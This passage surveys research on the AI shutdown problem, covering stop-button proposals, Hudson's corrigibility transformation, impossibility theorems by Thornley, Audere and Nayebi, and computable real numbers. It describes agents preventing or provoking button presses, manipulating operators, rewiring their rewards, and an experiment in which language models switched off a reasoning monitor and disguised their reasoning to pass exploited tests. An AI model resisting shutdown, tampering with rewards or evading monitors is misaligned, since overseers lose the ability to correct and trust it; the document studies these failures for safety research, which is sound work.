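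The formula also corrects a fault of utility indifference. Locking the door would raise the errand's value from 10 to 10.01 but lose the 1 for responding to an attempt, so the robot leaves the door open. The scale of the two terms still matters, because the robot would lock the door if that improved the errand by more than 1.

The agent therefore has a positive reason to keep the button working. In the post's example, people come to trust a friendly AI so much that they decide to destroy the button. Destroying it would lower B_s, so the AI has a reason to talk them out of it. If someone wants to press the button and can't reach it, the AI has a reason to help.

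The post lists several unwelcome effects. Because no attempt to press the button is certain to succeed, the agent has a reason to watch people closely for signs that they want it to stop, and to press the button for them. It also has a reason to keep people alive, possibly even in terrible conditions, since the dead can't try to press the button. The designer must also decide whose wish counts. If "nobody tries" covers all of humanity, the AI can operate freely only with everyone's consent.

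The main flaw, according to the post's author, is that the formula can give a high score to an AI that shuts down while its machines keep running. In one of the post's scenarios, people stop an AI that is turning the world into paper clips, but its drones carry on and kill everyone. Both terms of the formula are high because the AI itself did shut down. The author expects the remedy to be some measure of the agent's impact on the world, but the post doesn't work one out.

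A commenter suggested a more direct exploit, in which the agent disconnects the button, presses it to collect the reward for shutdown, and then carries on with V. The author replied that B also requires the AI to shut down, so disconnecting the wires lowers B_s. Later, however, the author described a loophole in the definition that lets the agent arrange to restart after shutting down and then pursue V without further concern for the button.

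The two also disagreed about whether the agent would frighten people to gain information. The author's training method simulates episodes in which people want to stop the AI and episodes in which they don't. The commenter suggested that an agent could begin each episode by acting menacingly. If people still didn't try to press the button, the agent would know that it was in an episode where V counted. The author answered that people's wishes in the simulation do not depend on the agent's behaviour, so the agent would learn no more by threatening people than by waiting.

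After several revisions, the commenter proposed a version he couldn't quickly break. The agent assumes that its actions never affect how much people want to shut it down. It receives B if that desire ever passes a threshold and V otherwise. Such an agent sees no benefit in hiding its purposes from people. But its assumption is false, since people do want to stop machines that threaten them. The commenter noted that anyone could win money from the agent by betting that people will want to shut it down as soon as it acts menacingly.

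An agent might not keep this false belief. The author argued that a neural network would accept the exception if every training episode contained it. The commenter thought a capable system would notice that ordinary physics explained everything except people's behaviour around the button. Outside training, it would find the exception gone, and nothing in its training would determine what it did next. The author admitted underestimating this problem. A follow-up, *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, proposes rewarding the AI for a causal connection between people's wishes and what happens, instead of for the outcomes it produces.

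The intervention may also be hard to define, because a learned world model need not contain a separate part for what people want. The post suggests training one model of physical events and another of people's actions, with human bodies as the only link between them, and then swapping in a person who wants to press the button. If the substitute behaves in ways that no real person would, the agent may learn to yield only to those strange attempts to press the button and not to a real person's.

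### Supposing the state of the button

Wentworth's *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* intervenes on the button and places two sub-agents inside one AI. The setting is the two-step model of Soares and colleagues. A task sub-agent chooses actions to maximise

E[U_N | do(unpressed), observations],

while a shutdown sub-agent maximises

E[U_S | do(pressed), observations].

Both must agree on each action. If either vetoes it, the AI takes a default action that the designer has chosen.

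Each sub-agent acts as if the state of the button were certain. The task sub-agent assumes the button will not be pressed, and the shutdown sub-agent assumes it will, so each agrees to hand over all control if its assumption turns out to be false. After a press, the AI therefore does whatever U_S ranks highest. Before a press, it can take only actions that both sub-agents consider at least as good as the default.

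This gives the AI a reason to build machines that can be stopped. In the errand example, the helper's stop circuit lowers utility by 0.01 but prevents damage of −1,000. The task sub-agent prefers to leave the circuit out, but the shutdown sub-agent is certain that the button will be pressed, so it expects the full damage and vetoes that plan. Utility indifference couldn't produce this result because its compensating term cancelled the damage. Wentworth's design does, but it uses two utility functions and a bargaining procedure instead of a single transformed utility.

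One commenter argued that the sub-agents could still agree to manipulate the button. Suppose three cases are equally likely. The button is pressed in the first and not in the second, and both cases are worth 0 to each sub-agent. In the third, the AI gains control of the button, which is worth 6 to the task sub-agent and −6 to the shutdown sub-agent. If the AI plans to leave the button unpressed in the third case, the conditional averages are 3 for the task sub-agent and 0 for the shutdown sub-agent. If it plans to press the button, they are 0 and −3, so both sub-agents prefer that it not press the button.

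Wentworth replied that this calculation conditions on the button's state, whereas the proposal intervenes on it. With an intervention, all three cases stay in both averages, so the task sub-agent expects 2 and the shutdown sub-agent expects −2 under either plan, and neither has a reason to prefer one. The commenter accepted the correction. Wentworth still described the claim that the AI won't manipulate the button as the least certain part of the argument. Bets with outside agents that hold ordinary beliefs might create a new incentive to manipulate it.

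Nothing in the design protects the button. Wentworth confirmed that the shutdown sub-agent wouldn't veto removing the button, since it acts as if the press will come regardless. The two sub-agents would therefore agree to lock the door for a gain of 0.01. The AI would also have no particular reason to avoid killing its operators as a side effect. The same commenter suspected that the AI might try to keep people away from the button. Each sub-agent depends heavily on an accurate reading of the button, which a person could disrupt by cutting a wire or blocking the camera.

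The designer must also choose the default action carefully. If the default is to do nothing, which is the obvious choice, and the shutdown sub-agent can't improve on that, it will veto everything. Another commenter worried that the sub-agent would veto long-term investments, such as an action that loses 1 now and gains 10 at every later step. A sub-agent that is sure the AI will shut down at the next step counts only the loss. Wentworth replied that the shutdown utility function need not count those losses and gains, so whether the sub-agent vetoes the action depends on how the designer writes that function.

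As with *Stop button*, the AI could lose money by acting as if the button were independent of the people who press it. To fix this, Wentworth would first try adding a third sub-agent that knows the real odds and trades on them, but had no argument that the AI would then have no reason to influence the button. Extending the proposal to many steps requires a sub-agent for each time the first press could happen, and one for the case where the button is never pressed. It also requires the sub-agents and the operators to agree on what counts as a press, even as the AI's model of the world changes.

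In the same discussion, someone asked whether Holtman's safety layer had already solved the problem. Wentworth thought that Holtman's agent would build successors that resist shutdown, because before the button is pressed it plans as if it will pursue the normal reward indefinitely. The reply was that a fuller version of the agent had chosen a stoppable successor in the factory simulations. Wentworth proposed a test in which the agent makes a single choice between a machine that always makes petrol cars and one that switches to electric cars after the button is pressed. He expected the simpler version to choose the machine that ignores the button, but was less confident about the fuller one.

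### Giving the agent a real way to refuse

Both forum proposals have the agent act as if it could not influence the button. Rubi Hudson of the University of Toronto released *Corrigibility Transformation* in October 2025 and last revised it in August 2026. This paper instead lets the agent refuse, but rewards it for not refusing. It treats shutdown as one kind of update to the agent's goal, since changing a goal is much like replacing the agent.

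The construction has four steps:

1. Every action a gains a yes-or-no choice. The agent can take a and refuse any update sent through approved channels (a₀), or take a and accept them (a₁). Refusing costs nothing.
2. For each state s, the designer or the agent calculates Q(s, a₀). This is the total reward that the base goal would yield, with later rewards counting for less, if the agent took a, refused updates and went on pursuing the base goal.
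3. The new reward is R_C(s, aᵢ) = Q(s, a₀) + δ · [i = 1], where the bracket is 1 if the agent accepts updates and 0 if it refuses. The bonus δ can be any positive number.
4. The agent maximises only its immediate reward, and receives it after choosing an action but before carrying it out.

The table applies this to the errand, with a bonus of 1 and a base utility that gives an unfinished errand 0.

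| Option | Base utility, refusing | Base utility, accepting | New reward, refusing | New reward, accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 10 | 6 | 10 | **11** |
| Prevent | 9 | 8.91 | 9 | 10 |
| Cause | 10 | 0.1 | 10 | **11** |

The robot refuses shutdown under the base utility but accepts it under the new reward, where preventing a press only wastes effort. It earns the bonus for being willing to stop, whether or not anyone presses the button, so it has no reason to seek a press either. Leave and Cause are tied, and if provoking the owner reduced the reward at all, the robot would prefer Leave. The rigged gamble is worth only 6 + 1 = 7, because a robot that refuses shutdown gains nothing from the arm.

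Hudson's forum version of the paper, *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, explains why the agent should have a real ability to refuse shutdown. If a button reliably forces shutdown, a prediction conditioned on the agent staying on after a press must rely on very unlikely cases. These may involve gods, aliens or simulations, and estimates of their value are highly unstable. If the agent can actually refuse, it can sometimes do so during training and learn what follows.

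### What the theorems cover

*Corrigibility Transformation* defines a goal as corrigible if guaranteeing that it survives approved updates, in any set of future states, would never change which actions are best. Hudson proves that the transformation turns every "basic" goal into a corrigible one. A basic goal doesn't value the agent's having a particular goal for its own sake. Until the first update signal, an agent with the transformed goal can earn as much base reward as the original agent. No other corrigible goal does better by the base goal's standard when that goal is certain to survive updates.

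The performance comparison assumes that the same action has the same outcomes whatever the agent's goal, apart from some chance that the goal stays unchanged. Holtman needed a similar condition, and a detector that reads the agent's goal would violate it. Hudson expects violations in practice to favour the corrigible agent, because people will be more willing to cooperate with it.

Further results cover interruptions during an action and tampering with the goal. Since the agent receives its reward before it acts, it can't increase that reward by altering its beliefs or its goal. If the agent has a rich enough set of actions, only a reward that ignores an action's actual outcome can make it accept interruptions in this way.

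Hudson claims that the basic construction meets four of the five requirements of Soares and colleagues, all but the one about new agents. The claim that the agent won't prevent a press depends on prevention reducing its reward. Hudson concedes in a footnote that the agent has no incentive to avoid ways of blocking updates that don't reduce its reward, and recommends ensuring that disrupting the channels reduces it at least slightly. This may achieve little in the locked door example. Locking the door improves the errand by 0.01 even for a robot that refuses shutdown, so the new reward is 11.01, and the robot locks the door while still being willing to be stopped. Under the paper's definition this robot is corrigible, because its reason for locking the door has nothing to do with the button, but the result is the same for the owner outside. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may block shutdown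 as an unintended side effect.

The basic construction also gives the robot no reason to add a stop circuit to its helper. An extension lets an agent refuse updates to every agent it creates, and to any agents those create, so building stoppable machines no longer puts the base goal at risk. It then subtracts a penalty from the value of any action that creates an agent without these properties. The penalty must exceed the largest difference between the base values of any two actions. If that difference is 15 in the errand, a penalty of 16 reduces the value of omitting the circuit from 10 to −6, so the robot includes the circuit even though doing so lowers the value by 0.01.

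This requires a list of the actions that create such agents, although the transformation avoids needing that kind of list for the button itself. The paper assumes the designer has the list and suggests that, in the short term, actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal could stand in for it. The extension's guarantee of equal performance compares the new agent with one that already faces the penalty, so it doesn't account for performance lost to the penalty. In the forum version, Hudson is open to treating new agents as a separate problem, alongside other irreversible acts such as starting a nuclear war.

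### Experiments with grids and language models

Hudson first tested the transformation in a small grid. An agent had to cross two tiles on its way to a target, and each tile shut it down with a probability of 90%. Only one tile used an approved channel, and each had its own button to disable it. The agent was supposed to disable only the unapproved tile and accept shutdown from the other.

Over 64 training runs, the transformed agent accepted approved shutdowns in 89.1% of runs with both tiles active and 92.2% with only the approved tile active. Both rates are close to the maximum, given how often the tile sent a signal. No other version exceeded 9.4%, including agents that received extra reward for accepting. An agent that could not refuse pushed the button that disabled the approved tile in 62.5% and 79.7% of runs. It behaved like the robot with the hard-wired switch, which obeys a press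 and so has a reason to prevent one. With the approved tile disabled, the transformed agent always reached the target.

In a second grid, agents collected fruit. Picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that would make the agent collect only ripe fruit. The transformed agent accepted the update in 95% to 98% of cases, depending on how much fruit there was, while a standard agent accepted it in about 5%. A large reward for accepting worked almost as well where fruit was plentiful, with 96% acceptance, but acceptance fell to 74% where fruit was scarce. An agent that couldn't refuse the update learned to avoid supervised fruit.

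The 2026 paper adds a test with three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. Each received 64 programming problems that it could pass only by exploiting the tests. A fourth model monitored their reasoning and would stop the code from running if it detected the exploit. When the models could switch off the monitor, they did so in 73.4% of cases on average. The rate fell to 1% when the prompt described the transformed goal. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%, and nearly all of them had come from Kimi-K2.5.

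These figures are weaker evidence for the transformation than the grid results are. The new prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor, but "without actually disabling the monitor". A model that follows instructions would behave the same way. The prompt also dropped an earlier instruction to avoid getting caught. Hudson did not train any of these models on the transformed reward, but suggests doing so as a next step.

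### Estimated values and the choice of decision theory

A reader of the forum version questioned whether the method suits current training, which adjusts a model's behaviour directly and does not have to calculate Q for every action. Hudson replied that a second output of the same network can estimate Q for a sample of actions, and that for language models it would be enough to estimate how good the situation is before and after each action. Hudson also notes in the paper that a predictor trained for accuracy might steer the agent towards actions that are easy to predict, and proposes having two predictors compete so that neither gains from influencing the choice.

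The reader also objected that the theory assumes an agent that chooses actions based on what they cause, whereas language models can reason in other ways. Hudson thinks training will favour causal reasoning and that developers could reinforce it, but doubts this would be robust. The forum version lists the reliance on causal decision theory among its biggest theoretical limitations, along with the lack of a definition for what it means to create an agent.

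Small margins become a problem again when Q is estimated. The theorems use the exact value of Q, but a trained agent has only an approximation. In the errand, Prevent is worth exactly 1 unit less than Leave because prevention uses up 1 unit of utility, so the robot hides the button if its estimate overrates Prevent by more than 1. Where prevention uses up only 0.01, an error slightly larger than that is enough.

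## Theorems that limit general solutions

Every construction so far fixes one fault and leaves another, and several theorems help to explain why. Each theorem lists conditions that seem reasonable for a useful agent and shows that any agent meeting all of them will sometimes interfere with its stop button or will have some other serious defect. A general solution must therefore violate at least one condition of every such theorem.

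### Acting on a preference about the button

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Thornley proves three theorems that apply to a broader class of agents than the expected-utility maximisers that Soares and colleagues studied earlier. Thornley's agents need not have a utility function. They have preferences between trajectories, which are whole sequences of situations and actions, and between lotteries, which give each trajectory a probability based on the agent's beliefs.

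The First Theorem covers situations in which the agent can choose Leave, Prevent or Cause, and its choice affects only the chance of a press. Preventing a press therefore uses up nothing, so in the errand, Prevent would lead to coffee worth 10 instead of 9. The table lists the theorem's six premises and Thornley's view of whether a solution could do without each.

| Premise | What it requires | Could a solution drop it? |
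|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | The agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available. | Perhaps. Armstrong's compensating term does, but it has other faults. |
| Backward Induction | The agent predicts what will follow at the next step and takes it into account. | An agent that couldn't think one step ahead would hardly be useful. |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The agent doesn't care whether it tried to manipulate the button, only about what else happens. | A natural candidate, but at most part of a solution. |
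| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between outcomes that the agent ranks equally makes no difference to it. | Possibly, but it is hard to see how this would help. |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. | Possibly, but it is hard to see how this would help. |
| Better Chances | The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y. | Minimally sensible action under uncertainty seems to require it. |

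Suppose the robot prefers finishing the errand to shutting down. Whether or not the button is pressed, the futures after Leave, Prevent and Cause differ only in which action the robot chose. The robot doesn't care about that difference, so it ranks the three unpressed futures equally and the three pressed futures equally. The actions then differ only in the robot's chance of finishing the errand, which is 0.6 for Leave, 0.99 for Prevent and 0.01 for Cause. By Better Chances, it prefers Prevent. If the robot instead prefers shutting down, by the same reasoning it prefers Cause.

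Armstrong's compensating term breaks Option Set Independence because it makes a button press worth whatever the robot would otherwise have earned. The robot prefers a fixed prize worth 12 to a press when the available errand is worth 10, but prefers the press when the errand is worth 20.

### Why indifference is rare

Under the First Theorem, a robot has no reason to interfere with the button if it has no preference between the button being pressed and unpressed. The Second Theorem shows that a useful agent will seldom lack such a preference. It keeps the assumptions of Option Set Independence and Transitivity and adds Completeness, which requires that for any two lotteries the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

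An agent is indifferent between two options when they tie exactly, so any improvement to one of them breaks the tie. In a preferential gap, the agent also prefers neither option, but it may still prefer neither after one is slightly improved. Completeness rules out such gaps, so a complete agent with no preference between X and Y must be indifferent between them. By Transitivity, any option it ranks above or below X is ranked the same way relative to Y.

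Thornley's example is an agent whose job is to discover facts. Its run can be short, ending in an early shutdown, or long, and in either case it discovers between zero and five facts. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when the runs are equally long. Suppose it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two. Then it must prefer this short run to a long run with one fact, and prefer a long run with three facts to this short run. So each short run can tie with at most one long run. Of the 36 pairs of a short run and a long run, at most 6 can be ties, and in the other 30 or more the agent has a preference about when it shuts down.

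Thornley concedes that the example is too simple, since a useful agent only needs to generally prefer more facts. But the more finely an agent distinguishes between outcomes, the more often it will care whether someone presses the button. By the First Theorem, it will then act on that preference if it can do so without giving up anything else it values.

### What a patient agent will pay

Interference usually takes time and energy, and in the errand the loss of 1 unit was sometimes enough to keep the robot from preventing a press. The Third Theorem is an argument against relying on such losses to discourage interference in every case.

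The theorem describes a trajectory as a list of the utilities the agent receives at each step, which ends with the word "shutdown" if someone presses the button. It assumes Option Set Independence, Completeness, Transitivity and two further premises. Pareto Indifference holds that the agent ranks two trajectories equally if they have the same utilities at every step and the button press, if any, comes at the same time. Patience holds that the agent will give up some utility now for a large enough gain later, and will refuse a gain now if the later loss is too large.

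Take a trajectory in which the agent receives i at an early step and j at a later one. In symbols, Patience means that, for some positive numbers e, k and l,

(i − e, j + ke) is better than (i, j), and (i, j) is better than (i + e, j − le).

In (i, shutdown), someone presses the button before the agent can receive j. Completeness implies that at least one of (i, j) and (i, shutdown) is as good as the other.

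- If (i, j) is at least as good, Transitivity makes (i − e, j + ke) better than (i, shutdown). The agent will give up e early on to avoid the press.
- If (i, shutdown) is at least as good, it is better than (i + e, j − le). The agent will give up e early on to bring the press about.

Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. Suppose it also doesn't mind whether it shuts down right after discovering the 50 facts or runs for one more step and discovers nothing. It then prefers zero facts followed by 101 to 50 facts followed by shutdown. It will therefore prevent the button press, using all the resources that could have found the 50 facts.

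More patient agents will give up more to interfere with the stop button. Patience also helps make an agent useful, so the designer has to trade usefulness against safety. Training with rewards that shrink quickly over time could produce an impatient agent, and Thornley thinks this approach is promising. It would work only if people could ensure that interfering required the agent to give up more than it was willing to.

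The other remedy is to make the agent dislike manipulating the button, which violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. Thornley imagines a training environment where an agent can block a person's access to the button but earns less reward if it does. After enough episodes, it stops blocking access. It may have learned a general aversion to interference, or only an aversion to blocking, which would still let it build a decoy button, make threats or persuade people not to press the button. Nobody understands trained systems well enough to tell which it has learned. Even a general aversion might be too weak if, after training, the agent met an opportunity far greater than any it had seen in training.

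Together, the theorems leave an agent with complete, transitive preferences few ways to be safe. It can be exactly indifferent about whether the button is pressed, which is rare and fragile, or interfering can require a larger sacrifice than it is patient enough to make. Thornley finds no premise for which it is clear both that a useful agent could learn to violate it and that violating it would keep the agent from interfering. His later work explores giving up Completeness.

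### Indifference and sensible betting

The Second Theorem shows that indifference to the button is hard to come by. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, which the LessWrong user Audere published in May 2023, shows what an agent loses if it has this indifference everywhere. The proof concerns any event that the designer wants the agent to be indifferent to, and it uses two conditions:

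- **Sane pure bets.** If two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
- **Weak indifference.** If one action has the higher expected utility when the event happens, and also when it doesn't, the agent prefers that action, whatever the two actions do to the event's probability.

An agent that broke the weak indifference condition would be willing to give up utility to change the chance of the event, and one that broke the other condition would make bad bets even when it could not influence the event.

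In Audere's example, Northland and Southland are at war and exactly one will win. The agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. A winning bet pays 1. The courier charges 0.1 for carrying a bet against the country he visits. He is a pacifist who tends to persuade the local king to surrender, so the country he visits has only a 10% chance of winning. In the table, the first letter is the courier's destination and the second is the side the agent bets on.

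| Action | Chance that Northland wins | Expected utility | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN | 10% | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| NS | 10% | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| SN | 90% | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| SS | 90% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

The two conditions produce a circle:

1. The agent prefers NS to NN. The courier goes to Northland either way, so the odds are the same, and 0.8 is more than 0.1.
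2. It prefers SS to NS. SS is better by 0.1 whichever country wins, and weak indifference tells the agent to ignore the change in the odds.
3. It prefers SN to SS, again because the odds are the same and 0.8 is more than 0.1.
4. It prefers NN to SN, because NN is better by 0.1 whichever country wins.

The agent is now back at NN, like Omohundro's traveller driving in circles. Audere shows how to build such a case for any utility function that distinguishes at least two outcomes, so choosing a better base utility function won't avoid the problem.

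The same result follows from a milder condition than weak indifference, which some might consider too strong. The milder condition requires only that an agent be indifferent between two actions when they have equal expected utilities given the event and equal expected utilities without it. Suppose action A is better than B both with the event and without it. Let C be an action with A's two expected utilities and B's odds of the event. C is better than B by sensible betting, and the agent is indifferent between A and C by the milder condition. By Transitivity, A is better than B, as weak indifference requires.

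A maximiser with the compensating term of Soares and colleagues remains indifferent to whether the button is pressed, but it makes bad bets. In Audere's example, it accepts a bet that creates one paper clip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does, no matter how likely a press is. The robot that left the stop circuit out of its helper made the same kind of bet.

One reader questioned whether a safe agent should bet as the first condition, sane pure bets, requires. Suppose an AI is tasked with raising human intelligence. It could run careful studies, or it could release a virus that raises intelligence at once and makes people love the AI so much that they never want to stop it. Both plans could leave the chance of a press near zero. The virus gets results sooner, so the condition favours it, because the condition depends only on the probability of a press and ignores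 that the virus keeps it low by manipulating people.

The same reader proposed an agent that considers two imagined cases, one where an intervention leaves the button unpressed and one where an intervention presses it. The agent maximises a fixed weighted sum of the base utility in the first case and the shutdown utility in the second, so it bets according to its weights instead of the real odds. If the weights were equal and money counted the same in both utility functions, it would stake 1 to win 1.1 on a press that had a 1% chance of happening. Audere advises looking for agents that violate one of the two conditions in limited, predictable ways.

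### Every solution needs a definition of interference

Another impossibility result concerns the designer's knowledge. It adds two lists of first actions to the two-step model: those that prevent a press, and those by which the agent presses its own button, directly or indirectly. The designer doesn't know everything on either list. A solution must choose the unlisted first action that ranks highest under the base utility, and must shut down after a press. The LessWrong post that called constructions ad hoc if they depend on such lists proves that every solution is ad hoc.

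Suppose some rule builds a transformed utility function without using the lists. When the list of preventing actions is empty, the maximiser of that function chooses some first action. If that action is then added to the list, the rule still returns the same utility function, so the maximiser makes the same choice, which is now forbidden. This proof requires only two possible first actions and the ban on prevention.

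If the designer did have the lists, a solution would be easy to write. The transformed utility could reward only the best permitted first action followed by the right response to the button. Any other solution would produce the same behavior. This utility function violates Option Set Independence, so the First Theorem doesn't apply to it. It can also satisfy both of Audere's conditions if the lists include every action that changes the chance of a press. The agent then chooses only among actions that don't affect that chance, so the circularity doesn't arise.

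The result is less damaging than it sounds, because the proof treats membership of a list as a label that someone can change while nothing else in the world changes. If prevention meant lowering the chance of a press, a rule could work out the list from the probabilities in the agent's model. But this definition may be wrong. A slight inconvenience to the owner lowers the chance of a press a little, and perhaps shouldn't count as prevention. The definition could also miss an agent that breaks its operator's legs, which surely should count, if the agent behaves alarmingly enough at the same time to leave the chance unchanged. A general solution needs some account of interference, and which agents are acceptable depends on the account chosen. Allowing the agent to choose at random, or to fall short of the best permitted action, doesn't remove this need, although it leaves more than one acceptable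 agent and might make the lists easier to teach during training.

### Rewards that an agent can replace

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, offers a result about agents that maximise a single stream of rewards. The agent sees only part of the state of the world and collects a reward at each step. A discount factor strictly between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. Proposition 1 assumes three things about the agent's world:

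- The agent can take an action OFF, after which it receives nothing for ever.
- It can take an action REWIRE, which permanently replaces its rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any ordinary reward.
- Some states are catastrophic for people but still earn the agent a positive reward.

Nayebi concludes that no single reward function can satisfy the five requirements of Soares and colleagues in every such world. The proof has a step for each assumption. The agent doesn't choose OFF while any other action is worth more than zero. It always chooses REWIRE when it can. For example, if ordinary rewards are at most 10 and the discount factor is 0.9, honest work is worth at most 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100, while a constant reward of 21 after REWIRE is worth 210. If the only way to a very large reward leads through a catastrophic state, the agent will enter that state. Nayebi adds that the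 proof also holds when the world depends on its entire history, because it uses only the rewards that follow OFF or REWIRE.

The proposition is more relevant to tampering than to stop buttons. OFF is the agent's own action, and the model includes no person who presses a button. An agent that doesn't switch itself off while it has useful work to do behaves as the third requirement specifies. In the last step, the large reward is only half of what REWIRE offers, so an agent with both options would tamper with its rewards and wouldn't need to cause the catastrophe. The proof therefore depends mostly on REWIRE and on the premise that the agent values the replacement rewards. It doesn't cover an agent that judges the future by its present reward function, because that agent would see no gain in the replacement rewards.

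The result also does not rule out guiding a safe agent with a single number. Nayebi's own remedy adds five separate utilities into one total, with weights that make safety outweigh the task.

### Thorstad's objection

The theorems apply only to agents that meet their premises, and Thorstad argues that a realistic agent may not. He questions the First Theorem's premise of Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. He leaves five other premises of that theorem unchallenged, though he notes that other philosophers dispute several of them.

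His restatement of the shutdown problem replaces the button with a request and limits the problem to specified circumstances. The agent must shut down when asked in those circumstances, must not try to prevent the request, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. He is interested in circumstances where the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, because arguments about that risk often assume that people could not stop a malfunctioning agent.

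Thorstad uses a dog to illustrate how a request can change an agent's preferences. The dog has picked up something disgusting on a walk and would rather eat it than not, but drops it when told to. In Thorstad's view, the First Theorem describes an agent that has received no request, so it doesn't show what the agent would do after receiving one.

He therefore adds an earlier step, in which a person may ask the agent to stop. A request can affect the agent's choice in two ways. First, it is evidence that carrying on would end badly, so the agent may come to prefer shutdown. The First Theorem still holds, because an agent with that preference falls under its second half and chooses Cause. Thorstad can accept this outcome because his version of the problem, unlike Thornley's, doesn't forbid causing a shutdown.

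A request also becomes part of the trajectory. An agent that respects people's wishes may not care whether it moved a button when nobody was asking to use it, but it will care whether it did so after someone had told it to stop. For this agent, Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation is false, so the theorem doesn't apply.

Thornley's 2024 paper already partly answers this. He agrees that an agent that always did what people wanted would shut down on request, but he thinks creating one could be very hard, because human preferences are complex and engineers can't see what goals training has produced. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall well short of perfect obedience without being willing to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. He gives the example of his dog, which often disobeys him but won't eat him. He adds that designers need to train a special aversion to manipulating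 buttons only if the agent would otherwise ignore such warnings, and that Thornley has not shown that it would.

Thorstad makes a similar complaint about a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They consider an agent in a situation it never met in training, and assume that it is equally likely to have learned any reward function that does well in the situations it did meet. For every reward function that favours shutting down, they build another by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. If the agent discounts the future only slightly, the new function favours staying on. With many such states, most of the candidate reward functions favour staying on. Thorstad rejects the assumption that the candidates are equally likely, because a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake either, even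 if it has never come across one.

These objections matter more for making a forecast than for finding a general solution, because a general solution must also work for a robot that doesn't value what people want. To that robot, a request is at most evidence that somebody is about to press the button.

### How one transformation avoids the theorems

Hudson's transformed agent accepts shutdown, gives up nothing to influence the button, and pursues the base goal as well as the original agent does. It can do this, although several of these results seem to forbid it, because *Corrigibility Transformation* gives the new goal a discount factor of 0. The agent therefore cares only about the reward for its present action. It never accepts a smaller reward now for a larger one later, so it lacks the patience that the Third Theorem requires. It also has no preference about anything that happens after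 it has collected its reward, including a button press, so it has no reason under the First Theorem to interfere. Nayebi's proposition doesn't apply either, because it requires a discount factor above 0.

Thornley considered such impatience and expected little use from it, because an agent that ignored every later step would seem to people to be "flailing wildly". Hudson's agent avoids this because the long-term planning goes into calculating its immediate reward, so the agent itself doesn't have to be patient. Measuring its utility by the base goal instead would make it look patient again, but Pareto Indifference would fail. The agent would prefer a trajectory in which it had accepted updates to one with the same base rewards and press time in which it hadn't, because accepting updates earns a bonus.

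Audere's proof applies, and the agent gives up indifference. It scores each action as if it were going to refuse shutdown, so it treats a press as an ordinary event with real odds. If Northland's victory represented a press, the agent would choose NS or SN, the two sensible bets, and would prefer NS to SS even though SS is better whichever side wins.

The drawback is that an outside incentive can lead the robot to cause its own shutdown. Suppose a neighbour promises the robot something worth 2 if its owner presses the button today. With the bonus of 1, Leave is worth 10 + 0.4 × 2 + 1 = 11.8, and Cause is worth 10 + 0.99 × 2 + 1 = 12.98. The robot therefore provokes its owner into pressing the button, then complies and shuts down.

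## Computable real numbers and how they are compared

The calculations so far have treated expected utilities as exact numbers. For example, Leave and Cause tie at 10, and locking the door is worth 10.01 compared with 10. A robot's program has to compute these numbers, and no program can always tell a tie from a very small difference.

### Numbers as programs

A real number x is computable if some program, given any whole number n, returns a fraction within 1/2ⁿ of x. For 2/5, the program can ignore n and return 2/5. For the square root of 2, it can start with the interval from 1 to 2 and halve it repeatedly, each time keeping the half that contains the root. After n halvings the interval has length 1/2ⁿ, so both endpoints are within 1/2ⁿ of the root. For pi, it can add up the terms of a series until the remainder is less than 1/2ⁿ. *Computability and analysis* (2012) points out that all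 real algebraic numbers, the real solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients, are computable.

Most real numbers are not computable. A program is a finite text, so all programs fit into one numbered list, and Georg Cantor proved that no numbered list can include all the real numbers. Specific examples of uncomputable numbers come from the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this correctly for every program. If one could, a second program could run the first on the second's own code and then do the opposite of what the first predicted, making the prediction wrong.

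Let s be the sum of 1/2ᵏ over every k for which program number k eventually halts. Running more programs for longer gives fractions that increase towards s, but there is no way to tell from them how close they are. If s were computable, a program could run them all until the total was less than 1/2ᵏ short of s. If program k had not halted by then, it never would, because its term would push the total past s. That would solve the halting problem, so s is not computable. An agent that adds up infinitely many possible outcomes therefore needs a known limit on how much the outcomes it has not yet added can contribute.

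A program can add, multiply and take the maximum of computable real numbers to any chosen precision. To find x + y to within 1/2ⁿ, it approximates each number by a fraction to within half that error, then adds the fractions. Multiplication works the same way, with extra precision if the numbers are large. To find the maximum of x and y to within 1/2ⁿ, the program approximates each to within 1/2ⁿ and returns the larger fraction. The result is accurate enough even if that fraction approximates the smaller number. Suppose the program approximates 10.01 as 9.99 and 10 as 10.02. It returns 10.02, which is only 0.01 away from the true maximum. So a program can compute the maximum without finding out which number is larger.

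The definition uses fractions instead of digits because a program that outputs digits can get stuck. Katayama (2019), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, gives the example of adding the binary numbers 0.01010… and 0.00101…. If both patterns continue for ever, the sum is exactly one half. A later digit that breaks the pattern could put the sum just above or just below one half, so a program might never be able to output the sum's first digit after the point.

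### Why no program can test for equality

Take any program P. Let x be 1/2ⁿ if P halts at step n, and 0 if P never halts. To find x to within 1/2ᵐ, run P for m steps. If it halts at some step n, return 1/2ⁿ. Otherwise return 0, which is accurate enough because x must then be smaller than 1/2ᵐ. So x is computable whether or not P halts.

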